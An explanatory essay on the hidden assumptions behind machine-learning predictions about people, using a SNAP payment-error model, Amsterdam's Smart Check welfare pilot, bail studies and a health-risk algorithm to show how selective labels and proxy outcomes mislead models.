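# Implicit assumptions in machine learning about human behaviour, data and labels

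## From people to records, labels and predictions

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. To predict which borrowers will repay or which benefit payments contain a mistake, a computer searches past cases for a rule that would have got most of them right, and an organisation then applies that rule to new people. Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use such systems. Every step from a person to a prediction rests on assumptions about people, such as that the people on file resemble those the rule will be applied to, or that what somebody wrote down is what matters. Developers seldom state these assumptions, and the usual test, which scores a system on past cases set aside for the purpose, does not check most of them.

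### One household becomes a row

The most common method is supervised learning, which *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes as finding a predictor from examples that already include the right answer. Joan Pruitt, a fictional woman with two children, has applied for the US food benefit, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). The model in her story is a real one, which Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, adapted from public code to simulate how states might choose which cases staff should double-check before paying.

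The model uses six kinds of fact about Joan's household, which are called features. The household has three people, an income of $1,850 a month, $1,030 of deductions from that income, and $1,100 of rent and utilities. Its benefit is 68 per cent of the maximum, and the state last approved the household five months ago. The features don't include the manager who changes Joan's shifts at a day's notice or the sister who minds the children.

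The label comes from an audit. Federal rules require each state to review a random sample of cases, and Joan's is one of them. The auditor goes back through the file, interviews her again and works out what the payment should have been. Joan's payment was $90 too high because her hours had gone up. In fiscal year 2024, any difference over $56 counted as a payment error, so her row gets a 1. A $50 error would have got a 0. If a caseworker had caused the same $90 error by mistyping her wages, the row would still have got a 1, because the label doesn't record who made the mistake.

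Training works on rows like hers from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The computer tries a rule, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts the rule to make one number smaller. That number is the objective. With *n* households, features *x*, labels *y* and a rule *f*, it is an average penalty:

average loss = (1/*n*) × [loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + loss(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

The simplest loss assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so the objective is the share of mistakes. Most systems use a smoother loss that penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones. Chohlas-Wood's rule is a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Whichever loss is used, training relies only on the features and labels. If a label is wrong, training fits the rule to it as strongly as it would to a correct one.

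A flexible enough rule can memorise its training rows, so a good score on them proves little. Developers therefore hold some records back. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the example of a lender with records of 1,000 people, which uses 600 for training and 100 for choosing between versions of the model, and leaves 300 untouched until the end. Chohlas-Wood held back all the records from fiscal 2024, including Joan's.

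### What an accuracy figure counts

Suppose the held-out test covers 1,000 households and the model gives each one of three scores, meant as the chance of a payment error. The numbers are invented, and a real model would give many more distinct scores.

| Model's score | Households | Audit found an error | Audit found none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
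| All | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

Somebody still has to choose a cut-off. Suppose staff check only the households at 60 per cent, including Joan's. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label. The model correctly flags 60 households and passes over 810, so its accuracy is 870 in 1,000, or 87 per cent. This is only two percentage points more than it would get by flagging nobody. The model also misses 90 of the 150 errors.

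The false positive rate is the share of households flagged among those that should not be, which is 40 of 850, or just under 5 per cent. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged households that should not have been flagged, which is 40 of 100.

Calibration concerns the scores before any cut-off. Of the 300 households scored at 20 per cent, 60 had an error, which is 20 per cent. The scores in the other rows also match the share of households with an error, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these records.

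If the agency lowers the cut-off and checks everyone at 20 per cent or above, accuracy with the same model falls to 69 per cent and the false positive rate rises to 33 per cent, but staff now reach 120 of the 150 errors. Which cut-off is better depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a needless check, whereas accuracy gives both the same weight.

### Independent draws

An agency cares about next year's households, but the 87 per cent describes last year's. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions that together justify using last year's result to predict next year's. The test records must have played no part in building the model. There must also be enough of them, since even with 1,000 cases, chance alone puts a margin of about two points either side of 87. Finally, every pair of features and label, whether already recorded or still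 to come, must be an independent draw from the same probability distribution. Textbooks call this "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

Dice rolls meet this assumption, but it is harder to meet with records about people. Independence means that one household's record gives no information about another's beyond what is already known about the population. A caseworker who misreads the same rule on forty files would break it. "Identically distributed" means that next year's applicants arrive in the same mix as before, and that a household with Joan's figures is as likely to have a payment error as one was last year. Individual wages can change, as long as the overall mix of cases stays the same. The benefit rules, application form and staff habits must not change in any way that alters who makes mistakes, even after the agency starts using the scores.

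From October 2027, a new federal law can require states to pay a share of SNAP benefit costs if their error rate is 6 per cent or more. Chohlas-Wood reports that states are already improving staff training and clarifying the instructions for applicants. If those efforts succeed, they will change the pattern that a model trained on data from 2022 and 2023 relies on.

Hardt and Recht illustrate the assumption with a sampler who picks US voters uniformly at random. They note that real voters may be out of reach or decline to answer and that populations change over time, but they set these problems aside, as they say is common in learning theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the assumption "not directly testable", though they add that weaker versions sometimes suffice. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) goes further and recommends giving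 up the idea of a true distribution behind social data. It proposes instead describing two finite populations, the people on file and the people in line for a decision, and stating how they are related. One practical advantage is that an agency can count its applicants but can't inspect a distribution.

### What makes something an assumption

Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in ordinary language, defines an assumption as a premise that a conclusion needs, whether or not anyone has stated it. This definition is more useful than the everyday one, a belief that somebody holds. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), a study of 22 practitioners, applies the informal-logic definition to machine learning.

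Plumer, in *Necessary Assumptions*, tests whether an argument needs a premise by supposing the premise is false and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. In one of his examples, from a law school admission test, a railroad that carries both commuters and freight serves neither group well, so a railroad that wants to succeed must pick one. That conclusion doesn't follow without the unstated premise that a railroad which serves its customers badly will fail. The test examines the argument rather than the arguer's thoughts, so a developer who recommends a model because of its score assumes that her records are typical, even if she has never wondered whether they are.

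Plumer is answering Stephen Norris and Robert Ennis, who deny that any significant unstated assumption is logically necessary. They have a point, because there is often more than one way to fill a gap in an argument. An agency with untypical records might test its model on the right people and find that it works anyway, but that would be a different argument, with new evidence. Ennis called the kind of premise at issue a "gap-filler". *The Problem of Missing Premisses* recounts that in 1982 he distinguished gap-fillers, which an argument needs to get from its stated premises to its conclusion, from backups, which support a stated premise, and presuppositions, without which a premise would make no sense.

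A known limitation narrows a conclusion, unlike an assumption, which the conclusion depends on. Chohlas-Wood, for example, explicitly restricts the SNAP analysis to the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, which share the same maximum benefits. An official who used the model in Alaska anyway would be assuming, quite possibly wrongly, that it also applies there.

Inductive bias is different again, and every learner needs it. Gordon and Desjardins quote Mitchell's classic 1980 definition, which covers any reason for preferring one generalisation to another apart from fit with the examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the need for it with somebody who guesses each morning for three days whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier days went. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible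 methods of guessing. Every method makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time.

Some computer scientists have concluded from results like this that there is no more reason to use one learning method than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the averaging treats all histories as equally likely, which amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it. Joan's case also needs such a bias. There may be no earlier household with exactly her figures, so something besides the data has to determine which households count as similar. Having an inductive bias is therefore not a fault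 in a model. Assumptions about people and records are easier to criticise, because they can hold in one office and fail in the next, and someone can often check them.

### From a good score to a decision

The reasoning that takes an agency from a test result to a decision about Joan runs roughly as follows.

1. The people on record stand for the people whose cases the agency will decide.
2. The recorded outcome measures what matters.
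3. Human labellers give the right answer.
4. What the record omits would not change the decision.
5. Behaviour is regular and stays the same.
6. Choices show what people want.

Therefore, a model that does well on held-out records is fit to act on.

What matters in premise 2 is often a construct, something nobody can observe directly, such as health need or creditworthiness. The record then holds a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the construct. A credit score, for example, is a proxy for creditworthiness.

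Two of the premises apply only to some systems. Premise 3 applies where the label is somebody's judgement, as it was in Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam tried out on welfare applications in 2023. The model used 15 features. The entry *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes their sources as data on address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The label was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. A bank's record of a missed repayment involves no such judgement, and a SNAP audit falls somewhere in between. Premise 6 applies to systems that take clicks or purchases as evidence of what people would like more of, so Joan's model doesn't need it.

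Freiesleben and Zezulka say that, in general, a measurement implies an inference only when combined with assumptions. For the last step, to a decision, they also require that the decision rule reflect what is useful, treat subgroups fairly and not harm the wider system. All six premises could therefore be true of a model that an agency still should not use.

A high held-out score is poor evidence that the premises hold, because the test relies on the same premises. The held-out rows come from the same source as the training rows, with the same columns and labels made in the same way, so checking predictions against labels cannot reveal a fault common to both. Suppose that auditors tended to overlook errors among people paid in cash. Training would push those people's scores down, and the test would count the low scores as correct wherever auditors had overlooked an error. The public SNAP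 file also leaves out households that auditors found to be ineligible, so no test on that file can show how the model would treat them. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, find the same problem where outcomes exist only for people selected by an earlier decision, such as borrowers whose loans a bank approved. Developers commonly train and test on those people alone, as if they were a fair sample of everyone.

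Better-designed tests share fewer assumptions with the model. Chohlas-Wood's labels come from random audits, which supports premise 1 for the eligible households that remain in the file, and testing on a later year partly checks premise 5. But nobody was acting on the scores in 2024, so the test cannot show what would happen if somebody did.

Training and test data can share a large fault, as they can in Amsterdam's case. The city built its training set from past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although staff had been flagging only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. A test set drawn from the same investigations has the same surplus of positive cases, so a model can be well calibrated on it and still be far off for real applicants. The city's cut-off was a score of 0.56. On records where half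 the cases are positive, that score means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7 per cent of real applicants are positive and nothing else differs, those odds are multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives a chance of about 9 per cent. This only indicates the scale of the problem, because the 7 per cent is a count of whom staff chose to flag. When the city ran the model on live applications in the summer of 2023, investigations mostly increased, but they were about as likely to find something as when caseworkers worked without the model. The city shelved the pilot that November.

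## Whether the people in the data stand for everyone else

The first premise is that the people on record stand for the people an organisation will decide about. It can fail in two ways, which need different remedies. The more familiar is under-representation. Suppose a hospital wants to predict who will miss an appointment, and only 200 of its 10,000 past patients live in the countryside, though a fifth of next year's will. A model trained on these records has few rural examples to learn from, and its mistakes about rural patients barely affect its overall accuracy on these records. But the hospital knows whether each of the 200 turned up. If they are typical of rural patients, it can give their records more weight or wait until it has more.

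The other failure is selective labels, where outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision let through or singled out. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court, and a bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid. More records don't help, because a larger set of loans still includes nobody the bank refused.

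*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) puts the difference in symbols. Let *X* be the features, *Y* the outcome and *D* = 1 the decision that makes *Y* observable. The developer wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the outcome for anyone with those features. Training on the available records estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among people with those features whom somebody had already picked. The two are equal if, among people with the same features, the decision was unrelated to the outcome, but loan officers and judges are supposed to base their decisions on the outcome they expect.

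*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls training only on accepted people the "naive solution". This mistake is possible in many fields. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found selective labels in medical testing, hiring, student placement, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation. In some fields, people are selected because someone suspects them rather than trusts them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child welfare, where some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, exist only for cases that staff chose to investigate.

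### A thousand identical files

Suppose a thousand loan applicants have identical files, with the same income, debts and repayment history. Half of them have relatives who would cover a missed payment. The loan officer finds this out in conversation, but the form has no box for it. Five per cent of the people with family help default, compared with 25 per cent of those without it. The officer lends only to the people with family help.

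| Applicants | Number | Would default | Outcome on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| With family help | 500 | 25 (5%) | yes |
| Without family help | 500 | 125 (25%) | no |
| All | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | for half |

The bank's records hold 500 loans and 25 defaults, so a model trained on them predicts a 5 per cent chance of default for every applicant with this file. The model is perfectly calibrated on the records, and a held-out test confirms its estimate because the same officer approved the held-out loans. If the bank then uses the model to lend whenever the predicted chance of default is under 10 per cent, it will approve all thousand applicants and expect 50 defaults, but 150 of them will default.

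The model goes wrong because the officer chose borrowers well, using information that the file left out. If the officer had tossed a coin instead, the 500 borrowers would have defaulted at about 15 per cent and the model would have been right, even with half the applicants missing. Every row in the bank's file is correct, and a file a hundred times larger would give the same 5 per cent with a smaller margin of error.

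Without further assumptions, the bank can only say that the default rate for all 1,000 applicants lies between 2.5 and 52.5 per cent. The rate would be 25 in 1,000, or 2.5 per cent, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and 52.5 per cent if all of them would have.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, the earlier decision is made by a caseworker, who reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to an investigator. The investigator can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people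 out of debt collection.

One of the 15 features was the number of addresses an applicant had on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how it arrives at a score. The city consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, which got some features removed but still wanted the project stopped. The council called the algorithm "disproportionate", and by its figures only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

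The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which produced the surplus of positive cases. The model therefore learned to tell cases apart within a group that somebody had already found suspicious, but the city planned to apply it to every applicant.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided to judge fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7 per cent for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent for Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged. The false positive rates were further apart, at 44 per cent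 for non-Dutch and 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants fared worse on the share of flags that were wrong, which was 40 per cent for them and 33 per cent for others.

The city also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. These errors were skewed in the opposite direction, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than foreigners.

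To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 investigated applicants with non-Western nationalities were investigation-worthy, and 50 of 100 with Western ones. A standard scheme weights the cases so that both groups have the overall rate of 55 per cent. Each non-Western case counts as 55/60, or 0.92, of a case if it was investigation-worthy, and as 45/40, or 1.13, if it was not. The corresponding weights for Western cases are 1.10 and 0.90. The model then trains on weighted records in which nationality and the label are unrelated.

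This worked on the earlier applications. The gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost vanished, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in its Algorithm Register entry that the model was better than a member of staff at picking out applications worth investigating, and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

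In the 2023 pilot, nearly 1,600 live applications went through the model, and neither claim held up. The city carried out more investigations but did not find errors in a larger share of them, and the bias had changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, decided to end the pilot. The city puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

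### How much of this was selection?

Training only on people who were already under suspicion can reverse a pattern as well as inflate the scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants with several past addresses have made an error, and 40 of 1,000 applicants with one address have. Caseworkers find several addresses suspicious in themselves, so they investigate 200 of the first group and find 60 errors. They investigate only 40 of the second group, all because their documents contradicted each other, and find 24 errors. If the contradiction isn't a feature, a model trained on these 240 investigations will estimate a 60 per cent chance of error for applicants with one address and 30 per cent for those with several. The actual rates among all applicants are 4 per cent and 10 per cent.

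Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam, where caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. If they were sending Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and a model trained on the results would have scored Dutch applicants too low and foreigners too high. The first model did err in that direction. However, prejudice in the labels would have had the same effect. Whether a file was "investigation-worthy" was a subjective judgment, and if investigators were quicker to say so of foreigners' files, the model would have learned that pattern too.

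The city's tests can't separate the two explanations, because experts re-investigated only the applications that the model flagged. An application that the model didn't flag was counted as correctly classified if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate, so for most applicants the caseworkers' judgement was treated as the right answer. Reweighting couldn't help either, since it changes how much each of the 3,400 cases counts but adds no information about people the city had never investigated.

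The reversal in the pilot is even harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports calls the decline in performance "difficult to attribute". A cut-off set too low for real applicants would explain the extra investigations, and the city could have raised it. But a low cut-off doesn't obviously explain why the errors shifted from foreigners to Dutch nationals. The reweighting may have overshot, or the applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021.

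The pilot was small, so the gap could also be due to chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and a tenth of all applicants were wrongly flagged, a gap of 22 per cent means that 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If a fifth of applicants were wrongly flagged, it would produce the same relative gap or a larger one about one time in twenty. The gap is therefore weak evidence for any detailed explanation of what went wrong, though it was a good reason not to go on.

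After stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, so the process was still biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, finds this uncomfortable and calls it "a decision to go back to the analog process". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated, and says the council had always said so. But she and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the cost of living and the paperwork claimants face.

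Chen's question is fair, but the pilot couldn't provide the comparison needed to answer it. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, and treat this as one of the options to assess. Amsterdam had measured its caseworkers on earlier applications, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city had no figures for caseworkers on the people the model screened.

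### Borrowing a lenient judge's outcomes

The best-known reply to the problem of selective labels comes from research on bail. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Liu and colleagues report that over 60 per cent of Americans live in places that use risk scores to inform these decisions. Defendants held in jail cannot miss a court date, so a model trained on released defendants has the same problem as the bank's model.

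Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly solved this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. In an invented example, two judges each get 1,000 defendants at random, so the two groups are alike. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 do. Of the lenient judge's 900, the 100 with the highest risk scores are then jailed on paper. If 40 of those 100 had missed court, that leaves 800 people free and 95 missed dates. The model has matched the strict judge's release rate with 17 fewer missed dates. Nobody had to guess what a jailed person would have done, because the lenient judge had released all 900.

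The study applied this to about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released just under 74 per cent of them. The study sorted judges into five groups by leniency and compared them only with colleagues who sat in the same place at the same times, where cases were assigned almost at random. The most lenient group released about 83 per cent of defendants. The next most lenient group jailed more people and had about 10 per cent fewer missed court dates as a result. If the extra people jailed had been those with the highest scores, the reduction would have been about 20 per cent.

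This is good evidence that the judges' private knowledge did not have the same effect as the loan officer's. Judges also released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model scored as riskiest, and about 56 per cent of those released failed to come back to court. If the judges had been picking out the safe defendants by some sign missing from the file, most of those released should have returned.

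The study's most quoted figures are larger but depend on more assumptions. They come from a simulation in which the model ranks every defendant afresh. Missed court dates fall by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail, or the jail population falls by up to 41.9 per cent with no more missed dates. The model releases some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to fill in their unobserved outcomes using those of released defendants with similar files. This is the same step that fails for the bank. The researchers also tested how the gains would shrink if jailed defendants were riskier than their files indicated.

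The comparison between judges can test only the effects of jailing more people, not of releasing the 17 per cent whom even lenient judges kept in jail. The main outcome is failure to appear, which a court can observe fairly directly. Re-arrest, which the study also examined, is only a proxy for offending. The study tested the model on past records, so it was not used to decide any cases in New York.

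In courts that do use scores, judges can overrule them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. This supports the New York result, but the other 10 per cent did at least as well as the algorithm, so private knowledge like the loan officer's does exist.

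### What the corrections assume

Researchers can also use differences between decision-makers to estimate what the records leave out. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* starts from an imaginary, "supremely lenient" judge who is assigned defendants at random and releases nearly all of them. The misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. Where no such judge exists, researchers can extrapolate from real judges.

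The bank could try this if it had a second officer who also got a random thousand applicants with the same file. Suppose she lends to the 500 with family help and to 200 of the others, chosen without any insight into their risk. She will see 25 defaults from the first group and 50 from the second. Going from 500 loans to 700 therefore added 50 defaults. If that rate holds, lending to the remaining 300 would add 75 more, for a total of 150 in 1,000, which is the true rate of 15 per cent. Neither officer's records would give this rate alone. But the estimate assumes that the 300 are like the 200. If the second officer could also judge risk well, the people she refused would be worse risks than those she accepted, and the estimate would be too low.

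*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to train a model, because a person who went without a label under one decision-maker might have got one under another. The method needs decision-makers who decide differently and cases that are assigned to them more or less at random, so it wouldn't suit a small bank with one loan officer.

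The 2018 paper on expert consistency proposes a different correction, based on experts' agreement. The model learns from human decisions where people are very confident, and from recorded outcomes everywhere else. If every officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, the model treats the refusals as evidence that such applicants are risky. This is sensible when the officers are right but harmful when they share a prejudice. The correction would not help with the thousand identical files. Officers accept half of them, so no decision looks confident from the file alone, and the model would rely on the misleading 5 per cent.

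*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions an analyst needs to get a single number. The first is that outcomes are missing at random once the features are known, so that accepted and refused people with the same file would have fared equally. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of file has some chance of acceptance. The first condition can fail when a judge sees things that aren't in the record, and for that case the paper derives ranges for certain ways of counting errors. The bank's range of 2.5 to 52.5 per cent is a crude example. If the analyst assumes, for instance, that refused applicants are no safer than accepted ones and at most five times as likely to default, the range narrows to 5 to 15 per cent. A manager who doubts that assumption can compare the two ranges to see how much it affects the result.

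In one medical version of this problem, even ranges are of little use at the bedside. When doctors expect no recovery after a cardiac arrest and withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind statistical corrections are hard to justify here, because the doctors' prognosis determines which outcomes are seen and may rest on signs that nobody wrote down. The paper scores a model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and compares it with experts' guesses about what would have happened to the others. It acknowledges that these guesses are imperfect. They may also share whatever pessimism led to the withdrawal, in which case a model that agrees with them has only reproduced that pessimism.

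### Random inspection

The most direct remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes. If the bank lent to 100 of its 500 refused applicants, chosen at random, about 25 would default. The bank would then estimate a default rate of 25 per cent among refused applicants, give or take eight or nine points, and an overall rate near 15 per cent. The cost would be the losses on the 25 bad loans. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives a method for choosing which outcomes to collect on a limited budget. For a given model and cut-off, it measures how much each additional group of outcomes would reduce the uncertainty about the worst losses, and ranks the groups by that reduction per unit of cost.

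The equivalent in welfare is to investigate some applications at random. The audits behind the US food-benefit model do this, so its labels avoid most of the problems with Amsterdam's. An office that wants to keep using a model can combine its scores with random checks. Suppose it inspects the 100 highest-scored applications in every 1,000, plus 45 of the other 900 chosen at random. Each of the 45 represents 20 applications, so three errors among them suggest 60 among the 900. With so few inspections, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about a dozen to about 160, but the office has some evidence about people nobody suspected and can collect more each month.

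Random inspection is expensive where errors are rare, and it also burdens the people inspected. If 3 per cent of Amsterdam's applications were fraudulent, 3,400 random investigations would have found about 100 cases, while the city's training set had more than 1,700 with a positive label. Some 3,300 people would have been investigated without having committed fraud, and Lighthouse Reports notes that applicants can find investigations stressful or even traumatic. A lighter check of the paperwork would be easier on them, but might miss what an investigator would find. In bail, a lottery would mean releasing people whom a judge thinks dangerous, which few courts would accept, so researchers there look for cases where chance has already affected the assignment.

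Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) objects to the use of random samples on other grounds. It criticises the growing habit in Dutch policy debates of treating such samples as "ground truth", the correct answers against which to check a risk profile. One example is the profile that DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used to look for misuse of student grants. The NGO Algorithm Audit tested the profile's three criteria statistically and found no support for two of them, type of education and age. The third, distance from the parents' home, did predict misuse, but Algorithm Audit still judged it inappropriate because it was strongly linked to migration background.

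Amnesty accepts that random sampling deals with sampling bias, but argues that it deals with no other kind. Selecting applicants at random doesn't change the social conditions that affect who breaks a rule, or how governments define and measure breaking it. Amnesty also argues that a pattern in the data does not justify treating people differently unless a tested theory explains the pattern. Algorithm Audit replied that its standard does require a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk. Amnesty finds that requirement too vague, since it doesn't oblige anyone to specify a cause or rule out other explanations.

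Amnesty is right on the narrow point. If investigators misjudge foreigners' files, they will also misjudge those chosen at random, and a model trained on their judgments will be wrong about foreigners even if the sample is representative. But that is a fault in the labels, not a reason to reject random sampling as a remedy for selection. A city with a random sample can also find the fault more easily, because it can have several people judge the same files without wondering how the files were selected.

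Amnesty goes further and says that patterns in random samples should be presumed spurious unless researchers have met strict scientific standards. This seems too strong for prediction, because a pattern in a large random sample can hold for next year's applicants even if nobody knows its cause. The case for requiring an explanation is stronger when the pattern is used as a reason to send an investigator to somebody's home.

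Amnesty endorses one use of random sampling, which is to choose whom to inspect by lottery instead of by risk profile. An office that did this would find fewer errors per inspection than one with a working model. But it would make no predictions about people, so it wouldn't matter who was missing from its old files.

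## Whether a recorded outcome measures what matters

The second premise is that the recorded outcome measures what matters. If it doesn't, a model trained on records from a perfectly fair sample of people can still predict the wrong thing. The premise is most doubtful when what matters is a construct, such as health need, because a construct can't be measured directly and the records can contain only a proxy for it.

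Psychologists and political scientists have worked with proxies for decades, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their methods to machine learning. The central idea is construct validity, the degree to which a set of measurements means what its users take it to mean and serves their purpose. No single test can establish construct validity, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence.

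One of their examples is the "value-added" model, which many US school districts use to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is unlikely to change that fast, so the ratings fail a basic test of reliability, that measuring the same thing twice should give similar results. Sarah Wysocki got a low score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all praised her. Her case is evidence that the ratings lack what psychologists call convergent validity, or agreement with other good measures of the same construct. A developer who checked only how well the model predicted held-out test scores might miss both problems.

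### Three faults in a label

A label can fall short of a construct in three ways, which often occur together but need different remedies.

The proxy may be a different kind of thing from the construct, as a medical bill is from an illness. It can still rank people correctly if the two rise and fall together. For example, if every patient received 70 per cent of the care they needed, the sickest would still have the largest bills.

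The label may contain errors that differ systematically between groups, which is called label bias. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by a larger amount. A model trained on these entries would overestimate men's heights more than women's, even though the websites ask for height itself rather than a proxy.

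Even an accurate record of the right kind of outcome can be the wrong label for a decision. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this target specification bias. It arises when the label records what happened under the treatment people received, but the decision depends on what would happen under a different treatment.

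In Tal's main example, from 1995, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, was working on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. One model, a neural network, did well on the usual measure. In 86 per cent of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died. Another model, which learned readable rules from the same records, learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors explained that fewer asthmatic patients died probably because they were treated more aggressively, often being sent straight to intensive care.

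Suppose that 20 per cent of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care, but only 5 per cent die with the intensive care they receive, while 10 per cent of other patients die with ordinary care. The records correctly show death rates of 5 and 10 per cent. A hospital that sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk would start with the asthmatic ones, whose risk without intensive care is twice as high as everyone else's. More records from the same hospital would show the same 5 per cent, and more careful labelling wouldn't help because the deaths were already counted correctly.

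### Medical bills as a measure of illness

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care a year. The first gets all of it, but the second can't take time off work for appointments and gets only 70 per cent. A model that predicts their bills perfectly will predict $10,000 and $7,000, and so rank the second patient as less in need. To rank equally, the second patient would have to need $10,000/0.7, or about $14,286, of care, which is about 43 per cent more than the first. This happens even if the model has no data on jobs or appointments, because a low bill last year predicts a low bill next year.

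Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found this fault in a commercial product. US health systems used it to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year.

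The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had access, rare for outsiders, to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with patients' later health records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm scored patients using their insurance claims from the year before, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but it did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent for the programme and asked the doctors of others in the top 45 per cent to consider enrolling them.

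Since the programme was for people with complex health needs, the researchers compared how ill patients with equal scores were. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same scores.

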